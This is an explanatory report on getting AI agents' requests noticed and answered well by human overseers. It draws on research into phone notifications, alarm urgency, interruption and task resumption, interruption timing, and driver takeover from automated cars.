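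The order of the landings made a large difference. Only three of the pilots who landed without windshear first missed the alarm in the windshear. The other eight pilots who missed it had not yet heard it in the experiment. A test alert at the start of a long agent task might similarly teach the overseer what to listen for, and it would also show whether the channel works.

### Sight, sound and vibration

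A visual signal works only if the overseer looks in the right direction, but it can stay on the screen until then. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* explains that pilots can receive an auditory alert without moving their head or eyes, and that they react to it faster than to a visual one. But a single beep is over in a second, and it disturbs everyone nearby. Vibration is more private, but the device must be touching the person or resting on something that rattles.

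*My Phone and Me* (Mehrotra, Pejovic and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,372 notifications on 20 people's Android phones and found that people saw them soonest, on average, when the phone only vibrated. A notification counted as seen when its recipient next unlocked the phone, and those that arrived while the phone was already in use were left out. The average delay was 3 minutes 21 seconds with vibration alone and 7 minutes 20 seconds when the phone was silent. The averages for sound alone and for sound with vibration were between roughly five and six minutes, but the paper's text and figures conflict on which was faster.

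The difference probably arises because people choose the mode to suit the situation, since adding sound to vibration is unlikely to make them slower. They may set a phone to vibrate when it is in a pocket or on the table in front of them, and turn on the sound when it is across the room. The figures therefore show how quickly people tend to attend to notifications in each mode, not how much an overseer would gain by switching modes.

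*An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (Pielot, Church and de Oliveira, 2014) also found that people viewed notifications fastest in vibration mode. But its 15 participants were no slower with a silent phone than with a ringing one, perhaps because people who silence their phones check them often. The two studies had only 15 and 20 participants, so their different results for silent phones aren't surprising.

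Mehrotra and colleagues also asked people whether they had noticed particular alerts. Participants said they had missed 15 per cent of them in vibration mode, 24 per cent with sound, 21 per cent with both, and 15 per cent in silent mode. The true share is probably higher, because the questionnaire appeared only after someone had dealt with a notification and so left out any that people never dealt with.

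In laboratory experiments, people generally react faster to a combination of signals, such as a light and a sound, than to either alone. Part of the reason is chance. Suppose someone notices a light after either two or six seconds, with equal probability, and the same is true of a vibration. Each takes four seconds on average. If the two delays are independent, a person given both signals notices at least one within two seconds three times out of four, and after three seconds on average.

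Pairing a light with a sound can also reduce missed signals, but the benefit is easy to overstate. If a person misses 30 per cent of lights and 30 per cent of sounds, and the misses are independent, they will miss both only 9 per cent of the time. Raveh and Lavie's experiments give reason to doubt that independence, because a demanding visual task also made people worse at hearing sounds. In the worst case, the person misses both signals on the same occasions, such as when concentrating deeply, and the combination still fails 30 per cent of the time.

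Combined and louder signals are also more annoying. Harsh alarms raise pilots' stress, and many pilots' first reaction is to silence the noise rather than work out what it means. Phone users also turn alerts down. In Pielot, Church and de Oliveira's study, 54 per cent of notifications arrived when the sound was off, but only 12 per cent when vibration was off too. An overseer who mutes an agent's routine messages may also mute its urgent requests.

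### Making a signal seem as urgent as it is

Designers of alarms try to make each signal seem about as urgent as the situation really is, a practice known as urgency mapping. Faster, higher and louder sounds generally seem more urgent. Judy Edworthy, Elizabeth Hellier and other researchers have measured how strong these effects are by asking people to rate sounds that differ in one feature at a time. A power law describes the results:

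$$U = k\,x^m$$

Here $U$ is perceived urgency, $x$ is a feature of the sound, such as the number of pulses per second, and $k$ and $m$ are constants that the researchers fit to the ratings. Doubling the feature makes the sound seem about 2.5 times as urgent if $m$ is 1.3, but only about 1.3 times as urgent if $m$ is 0.4. In these experiments, pulse speed had a much larger exponent than pitch, so speeding up a sound conveys urgency more efficiently than raising its pitch.

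The harder part for an agent is deciding how urgent a request is. This depends on the stakes and on how soon an answer would be too late. If a request to delete a table can safely wait until evening, it calls for a quiet message, even if the table is important. If the server's disk will be full in half an hour, a sound and a vibration make sense. If an agent is already deleting customers' files, the overseer's phone should ring until someone acknowledges the alarm or the software stops the agent.

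An urgent signal is harder to notice in a channel that also carries trivial messages. One participant in Pielot, Church and de Oliveira's study found email the most disturbing kind of notification "because the urgency often varies widely". If every email makes the same sound, the recipient has to look at a message to judge whether it can wait. Distinct sounds for different levels of urgency would help, but only if the most urgent one stays rare, because people get used to signals they hear often.

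### How long notifications wait

Phone users seem to respond quickly, judging by the median alone. In *Didn't You See My Message?*, Pielot, de Oliveira and colleagues (2014) recorded 6,423 messages on 24 people's phones over two weeks. The median delay before viewing was 6.15 minutes, and people viewed a quarter of the messages within 60 seconds. In the study of 15 people, the medians ranged from 3.5 minutes for chat messages to 27.7 minutes for emails, both at weekends.

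Some messages wait far longer than the median. In *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, Pielot, Vradi and Park (2018) found this pattern, known as a heavy tail, in 794,525 notifications to 278 phone users in Spain.

The two figures from the study of 24 people give a rough idea of what a heavy tail means for an agent. If the delays follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for waiting times with a heavy tail, then a quarter within one minute and half within 6.15 minutes imply the following:

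| Time window | Share of messages viewed in time |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25% |
| 6 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 63% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 3 hours | 90% |

This is an extrapolation, but it fits an earlier study by Mehrotra and colleagues. The curve predicts that people view 57 per cent of notifications within ten minutes, and the 20 people in that study clicked on 60 per cent of theirs in that time. Although the median viewing time is about six minutes, more than a third of requests would go unseen in a 15-minute window, and one in five would go unseen in a one-hour window.

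Dingler and Pielot (2015) collected more than 55,000 messages from 42 people and found that they were attentive to messages for 12.1 hours a day, and that 75 per cent of their inattentive spells ended within five minutes. But long spells take up more of the day, so a request that arrives at a random time is more likely to land in a long spell than in a short one. Suppose three-quarters of the spells last two minutes and the rest last an hour. In 100 spells, the short ones total 150 minutes and the long ones 1,500. A request that arrives while the person is inattentive then has a 91 per cent chance of landing in an hour-long spell, where it will wait half an hour on average.

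Many notifications never lead anyone to open the app. In the Spanish data, people opened the app for about 64 per cent of individual chat messages, but only 15 per cent of emails and 16 per cent of notifications from apps that don't connect people with each other, such as file storage and security apps. A notification from an agent's own app might well fall into the last group. These rates understate how many notifications people saw, since someone can read an email on another device or dismiss a notification after reading its preview. But they suggest that findings about chat messages are too optimistic when applied to notifications from agents.

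Social pressure is another reason to expect slower responses to agents. Participants in the 15-person study often answered chat messages quickly because a friend, relative or partner was waiting. Most people would probably feel less guilty about ignoring software.

Software can partly predict when a message will go unseen. Pielot, de Oliveira and colleagues used seven signals from the phone, including the time of day and how long ago the screen was last on, to predict whether the user would view a message within 6.15 minutes. The predictions were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for predictions based only on when the user had last opened the messaging app. When the model predicted a quick view, it was right 81 per cent of the time. An agent with a ten-minute deadline could use these predictions to avoid relying on a phone that its overseer probably won't look at, though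 about one in five predictions of a quick view would be wrong.

All of these studies collected their data on Android phones between 2013 and 2016, and none of them involved AI agents. Habits and phone software have changed since then, so the exact delays may be different now.

### What people notice when they watch an agent

An overseer can miss things even while looking at the right screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people overseeing an agent that operates a web browser by clicking and typing. Each of the 22 participants did eight online tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others. Every website contained one dark pattern, a design that steers users towards something they may not want, such as a box already ticked to share their data. The participants didn't know the study was about dark patterns.

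For the oversight tasks, participants watched recordings of Operator, with its written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when overseeing Operator. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and worse results in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by nine percentage points.

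Some of the improvement probably came from Operator itself. When Tang and colleagues tested it without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those five tasks, overseers avoided the dark pattern 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone.

The overseers often succeeded without noticing the manipulation. They tended to end a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and otherwise accepted its choices. They almost always checked its work when it explicitly asked for confirmation. This is encouraging evidence that people respond to blocking requests, although these overseers were already watching the screen.

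Tang and colleagues conclude that oversight caused attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the agent's path and overlook everything else. Four participants said they had looked only at the item Operator selected, and two had inspected only the browser tab it opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the plan and the actions, often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made its choices, which took attention away from the websites.

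The numerical evidence for narrowed focus is weaker than the interview evidence. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 per cent of the tasks they oversaw and 59 per cent of those they did alone. With about 176 answers in each condition, that gap could easily be due to chance. The study also didn't track participants' eyes, and watching a recording gives people less opportunity to explore a page than using it does. Narrowed focus plausibly explains what participants described, but the experiment doesn't establish how common or harmful it is.

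Overseers may be poor judges of their own attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that participants could describe times when their oversight had slipped but might not recognise a lapse as it happened. Asking overseers whether they notice an agent's requests is therefore unreliable. A better test is to send requests at known times and record how many get a response.

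### When a stronger signal does not help

Making a signal more salient helps most when the overseer is already using the device. Mehrotra and colleagues compared two kinds of notification that arrived while people were using their phones. Some covered part of the screen until the user clicked or dismissed them, and others appeared only as an icon in the notification bar. People dealt with the first kind in 12 seconds on average and the second in 26. The apps also differed, so the display may not account for the whole 14-second gap. Even the full 14 seconds is small compared with the delay when notifications arrived while people were not using their phones, because they then took several minutes on average just to unlock them.

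Making a signal more salient helps little if it is unlikely to reach the overseer. Let $a$ be the chance that a signal on a given channel can reach the overseer's eyes, ears or skin within the time window, and $d$ the chance that they notice it if it does. The chance that they notice it in time is $a \times d$. Suppose a designer makes the signal much stronger and raises $d$ from 0.7 to 0.95. If the overseer is near the device 90 per cent of the time, the chance of noticing rises from 63 to 86 per cent. If the overseer is near it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance rises from 14 to 19 per cent. In the second case, keeping the original signal but switching to a channel with an $a$ of 0.6 would raise the chance from 14 to 42 per cent.

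The coding agent in the earlier example could signal the developer only through a terminal window, two floors above the developer's meeting. The window could flash red and beep for the whole hour without the developer noticing. The developer would be more likely to notice an ordinary text message to the phone on the meeting-room table.

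## What an interruption costs and when to make it

A developer who reads a text message during a meeting has to stop following the meeting. Answering takes time, and so does catching up afterwards. The developer may also miss something or make a mistake. The disruption depends partly on when the message arrives, so software can sometimes make a request much less disruptive by holding it for a few minutes.

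### Why people lose their place

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) explains what happens to a task while a person attends to something else. In this theory, a goal is a mental note of something to do, such as "correct the tax rate in column F". Altmann and Trafton treat goals as ordinary memories, which fade and get mixed up with one another. When people ask themselves what they were doing, they recall whichever goal is most active at that moment. Earlier theories often treated goals like a stack of plates, in which finishing the top goal uncovers the one below, intact.

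A goal's activation depends on how often and how recently the person has used it:

$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the activation, $n$ is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and $T$ is the number of seconds since they formed the goal. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person concentrating on a goal can bring it to mind about ten times a second.

Suppose the developer spends two seconds committing the tax-rate goal to memory. That counts as 20 uses, so the goal's activation is $\ln(20/\sqrt{2})$, or about 2.65. Then an agent's request keeps the developer from thinking about the tax rate for 30 seconds. $T$ rises from 2 to 32 seconds, and activation falls to about 1.26. The decline is steep at first and then slows, because each fourfold increase in $T$ lowers activation by about 0.69.

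Meanwhile, the request has given the developer new goals. If the developer began forming the goal "check who uses this table" 12 seconds ago and also used it 20 times, its activation is about 1.75. It is now more active than the tax-rate goal, so it comes to mind instead, even if the developer has already answered the request. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the most active competing goal the interference level. Activation also fluctuates randomly, so the developer sometimes recalls the wrong goal even when the right one is slightly more active on average.

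A cue can bring the old goal back. Seeing column F might add 0.8 to the tax-rate goal's activation and raise it to 2.06, above its competitor's. But the cue works only if the developer has already linked it to the goal by attending to both at about the same time. A request that covers the spreadsheet hides the cue when the developer needs it.

Altmann and Trafton tested the theory with a computer simulation of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move disks between pegs and have to set goals aside and return to them. Goals in real work are more complex than "move disk 3 to peg B", and people can often reconstruct them from a half-finished document. The formula is a simplification that works best over periods of up to a few tens of seconds.

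### Before and after the interruption

The theory suggests that a few seconds of preparation should help, because the person can strengthen a goal before leaving it. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, divide an interruption into stages to test this. The interruption lag runs from the alert to the start of the interrupting task, and the resumption lag from the end of the interrupting task to the first action on the original one. For the developer, the stages might look like this:

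| Time | Event | Stage that begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A banner announces the agent's request | Interruption lag (8 s) |
| 8 s | The developer opens the request | Interrupting task (60 s) |
| 68 s | The developer sends an answer | Resumption lag (6 s) |
| 74 s | The developer types in the spreadsheet again | Original task |

In the experiment, 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned tank missions on a computer in three 20-minute sessions. Ten times in each session, the software switched them to a different task for about 30 seconds. Eight people got an eight-second warning, and the other nine got none. The software also moved the mouse cursor and deselected all the windows, so that people couldn't use these to find their place.

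People who were warned of interruptions prepared for an average of 13.5 out of 30, judging by what they said aloud, compared with 3.1 for people who weren't warned. They prepared mostly by naming something to do when they came back. In the first session, people with a warning resumed their task about four seconds faster. By the third session, people without one had learned to resume about as quickly.

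Even in the first session, people waited eight seconds to save four, because the software froze the keyboard and mouse during the warning. Trafton and colleagues suggest that a warning of one or two seconds might be enough. An agent's blocking request can avoid making the overseer wait if it appears as a banner and leaves the keyboard usable. The overseer can then finish a sentence before opening the request, while the action stays on hold.

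### Longer and harder interruptions

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) measured how the resumption lag, the time people take to resume a task, grows with the length of an interruption. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the software switched them to following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. In the first experiment, 12 students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they were not interrupted.

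The second experiment, with another 12 students, used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. This curve fitted the average lags closely:

$$\text{resumption lag} = 1.03 + 0.19\,\ln(d) \text{ seconds}$$

where $d$ is the length of the interruption in seconds. The lag rises from about 1.24 seconds after a three-second interruption to 1.80 seconds after 58 seconds, and most of the increase comes in the first 15 to 25 seconds. Halving the time it takes to answer a request, whether from 60 seconds to 30 or from 20 to 10, would shorten the resumption lag by only 0.13 seconds. The main benefit of a request that is quicker to answer is the answering time it saves.

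This pattern helps explain why some earlier experiments showed no effect of length. They compared interruptions of 30 seconds or more, where the curve is already nearly flat, or used measures too coarse to detect a fraction of a second. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also found that people solving a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi took longer to retrieve a goal after longer interruptions.

Monk and colleagues' third experiment tested 36 students with interruptions of varying difficulty. The average lag was 1.32 seconds after a blank screen, 1.61 after the aeroplane task and 1.79 after a memory task with spoken letters. With the memory task, the lag also grew faster as interruptions got longer, probably because people had little chance to rehearse what they had been doing. Deciding whether an agent may delete a database table is probably closer to the memory task than to the blank screen.

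### Mistakes after a few seconds away

A delay of a second or two hardly matters by itself, but an interruption can also cause errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat seven steps in a fixed order, using the letters of the word UNRAVEL to remember it. Each step required a small decision about letters and digits on the screen. Every six steps or so, the students had to type a short code and then resume the sequence where they had left off.

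| Average length of interruption | Wrong step right after it | Wrong step at other times |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions caused about one extra mistake for every 25 interruptions, and the shorter ones about one for every 43. The students lost their place in the sequence but were no worse at making the decision within a step. The effect was gone by the second step after the interruption.

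The shorter interruptions took about as long as an ordinary step, so memory fading with time can't fully explain the errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that looking away from the sequence breaks the mental links that normally lead from one step to the next. Requests that a person can approve with one tap save time, but they can still cause errors if that person is carrying out a procedure from memory, such as moving a live database to a new server. A written checklist would probably prevent many of these errors, since the students had nothing on the screen to mark their place.

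### Returning to work in an office

In an office, people choose when to return to an interrupted task, and they often do other things first. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded how 27 people at Microsoft used their computers over two weeks. If someone switched to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, they counted the switch as a response to it.

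| | Email | Instant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a switch within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| Average time before returning to any suspended application | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further average time before resuming the interrupted work, after an immediate switch | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |

People who opened an email straight away took about 26 minutes, on average, to get back to work. They spent much of that time on other messages and applications. After 27 per cent of alerts, they began to return but had still not resumed work in their original window two hours later.

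People returned faster to windows that were still at least three-quarters visible than to mostly covered ones. This fits the theory that cues revive old goals, though people may also arrange their screens so that important work stays in view. An agent's request in a narrow side panel would at least leave the person's work visible as a cue.

A better cue doesn't always produce a measurable benefit. In *Souffleur*, Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026) used a short game to interrupt 48 people who were talking to an AI voice assistant. Half saw a summary of the topics so far, and the others saw an ordinary transcript. The two groups resumed about equally well. The conversations were short, and the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

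Microsoft's logs also don't show how much of the delay the alerts caused, because people might have taken a break anyway. Iqbal and Horvitz came closer to testing this in *Notifications and Awareness* (2010) by asking 20 people to turn off email notifications for a week. The share of time these people spent in their main work applications rose only from 33 to 35 per cent. Twelve of them opened their email program less often than in the week before, and eight opened it more often. Some of that split may be ordinary weekly variation, but several people said they checked more because they no longer knew when mail arrived. Silencing an agent could similarly lead an anxious overseer to keep checking on it.

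An interruption can also strain people without slowing the task it interrupts. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke (2008) had 48 students answer a set of emails, with or without interruptions by phone and instant message. Not counting the time spent on interruptions, the interrupted students finished about a tenth faster with no measurable loss of quality, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. They seem to have compensated by working harder. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether people could keep this up all day.

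### Where the 23 minutes come from

In interviews with Gallup in 2006 and the magazine *Fast Company* in 2008, Mark said that when people resumed interrupted work on the same day, they took an average of 23 minutes to return to it. That number, sometimes given as 23 minutes and 15 seconds, is popularly cited as the time people need to regain their focus after an interruption. It seems to come from the research behind *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), in which Mark, Victor González and Justin Harris observed 24 office workers, though the paper gives an average of about 25 minutes.

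The figure measures how long people stayed away from a piece of work. They typically worked on two other things in between, and in some cases they had chosen to switch themselves. Someone who leaves a report to take a call and then spends 20 minutes on an urgent invoice is away for more than 20 minutes, but may need only a few seconds to find the right paragraph again.

The difference matters when estimating the cost of an interruption for the expected-cost rule. At $90 an hour, 23 minutes of lost work would cost about $35, and an agent that used this figure would stay silent about many risks worth raising. The figure is too high because people spent most of the 23 minutes doing other work. A resumption lag of two seconds costs five cents, which is far too low because it ignores the time spent answering, the extra mistakes, the stress and the chance that the person drifts into something else.

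### Why laboratories find seconds and offices find minutes

Fading memory can explain only a small part of the gap. If Monk and colleagues' curve held for a half-hour interruption, far longer than any they tested, the resumption lag would still be only about 2.5 seconds.

Most of the gap arises because the two kinds of study measure different things. In the laboratory, the software puts the original task back on the screen, and the delay is measured from then until the first click. In an office, nobody ends the interruption, so the measured delay includes time the person spends reading other emails. Iqbal and Horvitz also counted a task as resumed only once someone had spent more than 15 seconds in the suspended application, so every laboratory lag described above would have been too short to count as a delay by their definition.

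Office workers also have more to reconstruct when they return to a task. A student programming a video recorder needs to remember which button comes next, while a developer may need to remember why a calculation fails in one case and which three files are involved. A few very long absences raise the office averages too. The 16-and-a-half-minute average for email had a standard deviation of more than 27 minutes, so the typical delay was probably well below the average.

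An agent's designer can do something about both kinds of delay. Keeping the overseer's work visible during a request may save seconds. The minutes lost depend more on where the request takes the overseer. If answering means opening an inbox with 40 unread emails, a one-minute question may lead to a half-hour detour. A prompt that the overseer can answer where it appears, and that then closes, offers fewer distractions.

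### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

Daniel McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguished four ways for software to decide when an interruption begins. An agent could use any of them:

| Method | How it works | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The interruption starts at once | A prompt takes over the screen |
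| Negotiated | The software announces it, and the person chooses when to start | A banner offers "answer now" or "later" |
| Mediated | Another program judges when the person is free | An assistant holds the request until a meeting ends |
| Scheduled | Interruptions come at times fixed in advance | The agent sends its questions on the hour |

McFarlane had 36 people play a computer game in which they caught falling characters, and interrupted them with a matching task. No method of interrupting was best on every measure. Letting people negotiate when to do the matching task gave the best results overall, but they sometimes put it off. When the interruption was immediate, they dealt with the task most promptly but made more mistakes in the game.

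This favours negotiation for blocking requests, because a short delay usually does little harm and the overseer has information the software lacks, such as how close they are to solving a problem. But negotiation depends on the person noticing the announcement, so the banner needs a "later" button that also serves as an acknowledgement.

The other two methods don't require the overseer to make an extra decision. How well mediation works depends on how well the program guesses whether the person is free. Scheduling is predictable, so the person can prepare, but a question that comes up just after the hour has to wait almost an hour.

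### Waiting for a breakpoint

A mediating program has to identify good moments to interrupt. The theory of memory for goals suggests interrupting at breakpoints, when a person has just finished a unit of work and has fewer unfinished goals to forget. A breakpoint can be small, such as sending an email, or large, such as finishing a report.

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey interrupted 16 people during everyday computer tasks, either at random moments or at moments they had predicted would be good or bad based on the task's structure. People found interruptions at the predicted good moments less annoying and frustrating. Shamsi Iqbal and Bailey then found that people resumed their tasks more slowly and felt worse when interrupted during periods of high mental workload.

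These experiments relied on researchers analysing the tasks in advance. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (2008), Iqbal and Bailey tested software that detected breakpoints while people worked. Holding notifications until a breakpoint made people less frustrated and quicker to react than delivering them immediately. Notifications about the current task could come at smaller breakpoints, while those of general interest were better left for larger ones. A request from an agent working on the same code as the developer might therefore suit a short pause, while a question about a hotel booking should wait until the developer has finished.

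*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers using an AI assistant that offered unprompted suggestions. The developers engaged with 52 per cent of the suggestions that came at boundaries in their work, such as just after they had saved changes to the project's history, and dismissed 62 per cent of those that came mid-task, such as after they had rejected an edit. The timing may not explain the whole difference, because someone who has just rejected one suggestion may not want another. The rates also may not apply to requests for a decision, because these were optional suggestions about code quality that developers could dismiss at no risk.

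The breakpoints that matter here are those in the overseer's work, which are harder for software to find than those in the agent's. An agent that has just finished a subtask is at a natural place to ask a question, but its overseer may be halfway through a calculation. To find the overseer's breakpoints, the software needs information about the overseer, such as a calendar, the end of a call or a pause in typing. Each of these can mislead. A pause in typing, for example, may mean that the person has finished or that they are thinking hard.

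### Which of an agent's requests can wait

A request can wait for a breakpoint if little is lost in the meantime. That depends on the time window and on what else the agent can do while it waits. These are reasonable starting points:

| Request | Effect of waiting | When to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two page layouts to use | Small, if the agent can do other work | At a large breakpoint, together with other questions |
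| Whether to delete a table that looks unused | The agent may stall, but the data is safe | At the next breakpoint, within an hour or so |
| What to remove from a disk that will be full in 30 minutes | The time left to act runs out | At a breakpoint only if one comes very soon |
| How to respond to files that are already disappearing | The harm grows every second | Immediately |

Some busy spells last for hours, so a request that waits for a breakpoint also needs a maximum delay, as in the policy that Achloptas and Horvitz analysed, which Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, also call bounded deferral. For a request with a deadline, the longest safe delay is

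$$D_{\max} = T_{\text{window}} - t_{\text{response}}$$

where $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time the person needs to notice the request, understand it and answer, plus the time for the answer to take effect. It should be a cautious estimate, such as the time within which the person responds to nine requests out of ten.

The disk in the example will be full in 30 minutes. If the developer is at a desk, notices nine out of ten banners within five minutes and needs another five to decide, the software can spend up to 20 minutes looking for a breakpoint. If the developer is away from the desk and has only a phone, notifications go unnoticed for much longer, according to the earlier estimates. With five minutes left for the decision, the developer would see only about 70 per cent of requests in time if the software sent them immediately, and 63 per cent if it waited ten minutes. The software should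 send a request like this to the phone at once, because waiting makes a late answer more likely and the software knows little about what the person is doing.

The software should count the delay from when the agent first needed the overseer. If the clock restarts whenever the overseer begins another call, a series of short calls can postpone the request past its deadline. A "later" button should have the same limit, and it would help to show the latest time beside it, as in "later, but before 3.20".

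Several agents may wait for the same breakpoint. If four of them hold their requests until a meeting ends, the developer is interrupted once instead of four times, but the requests form a queue. At five minutes per decision, the last one waits another 15 minutes before the developer starts to read it. The software has to subtract that wait from the last request's maximum delay, or put the request with the nearest deadline first.

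## What the overseer must know before deciding

A developer who answers an agent's request within seconds can still give the wrong answer if they know too little about the agent's work. Suppose the agent asks whether it may delete a table called `invoices_old`, and the developer, just out of an hour-long meeting, taps "approve". The developer assumes the agent is working on a test copy, but it switched to the live database 20 minutes earlier.

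### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them that matters to their task. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. For the developer, this means seeing that the agent wants to delete `invoices_old`, understanding that the only copy of last year's invoices would disappear, and anticipating that the accountants will need them in the spring.

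People can perceive a fact correctly and still misunderstand it. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, cites the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is much gentler. An overseer who approves the right command on the wrong database makes a similar mistake.

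People who supervise automation tend to lose situation awareness, which makes them slower or worse at taking over when the automation fails, a pattern called the out-of-the-loop problem. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied this with a navigation task in which people had varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. After the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. They had mostly kept track of the basic facts but understood less of what the facts meant. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

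Endsley and Kiris think the main cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a program choose a route don't have to work out why it beats the alternatives, as they would if they chose it themselves. Too much trust in the automation, fading skills and missing feedback can add to the problem. A developer in a meeting is further out of the loop than these participants, because the developer isn't even watching.

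### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured this problem most thoroughly in automated driving. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film but has to take over when the car issues a takeover request. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the hazard, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show some of the reasons:

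| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

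The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. In the first row, drivers who had more time took over more slowly. A slower response can be a more careful one, since drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their posture first, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

Averages also hide how much drivers differ. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. Each person did this both after monitoring the car and after reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their responses were slower and more variable when they had been reading. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to allow for the whole range instead of the mean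 or median. Eriksson warns that a lead time taken from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when they have no need to hurry.

A deadline based on the mean takeover time can be too short for many drivers. In the slowest condition in the meta-analysis, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, about 41 per cent of drivers needed longer than the mean, and one in ten needed more than 32 seconds.

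*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and concludes that no fixed amount of time for taking back control suits every driver and situation. It proposes predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies it compares, the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Giving drivers far too much time also worsens outcomes, partly because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

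### Regaining good control

A driver who has taken over from an automated car may not be driving well. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a 2020 presentation, Martens and Zhang point out that their meta-analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well.

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed how 37 drivers in a simulator took back control from an automated car. The car handed over control either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane. After roughly the first ten seconds, they steered more steadily when handovers came at regular intervals, so expecting a handover seems to help people recover from it.

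The second stage also varies more than the first. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers pressed the takeover button after 3.12 seconds on average, and the slowest took 5.55 seconds. They then needed 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the vehicle, and the slowest took 21.2 seconds.

Estimates of how long this stage lasts depend heavily on the measure. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) found that speed and steering settled within eight to ten seconds. They also describe experiments in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control, and the average times ranged from 11.5 to 28.7 seconds. In another experiment they cite, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over.

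Drivers also need time to look for hazards. In a simulated car, people who had been playing a tablet game had either four or six seconds' notice before taking control. Those with four seconds looked at 29 per cent of the potential hazards that the experimenters had placed along the road. Those with six seconds looked at 47 per cent, so they knew more about the road ahead.

The time an overseer takes to tap "approve" is weak evidence of whether they understood the agent's request, much like the time a driver takes to touch the wheel is weak evidence of whether they understood the road ahead. A company that tracks only response times could make decisions worse by rewarding people who answer before they have read enough.

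### Where the comparison with office work fails

A designer can't use the driving figures to work out how long an overseer needs. A driver who looks up sees the road immediately and has probably seen thousands of similar roads. A developer returning to an agent sees only its latest message, and has to look through an hour of earlier actions to find the reasons for it. If the agent took 200 actions, reviewing each for five seconds would take nearly 17 minutes, so in practice the developer will rely on a summary.

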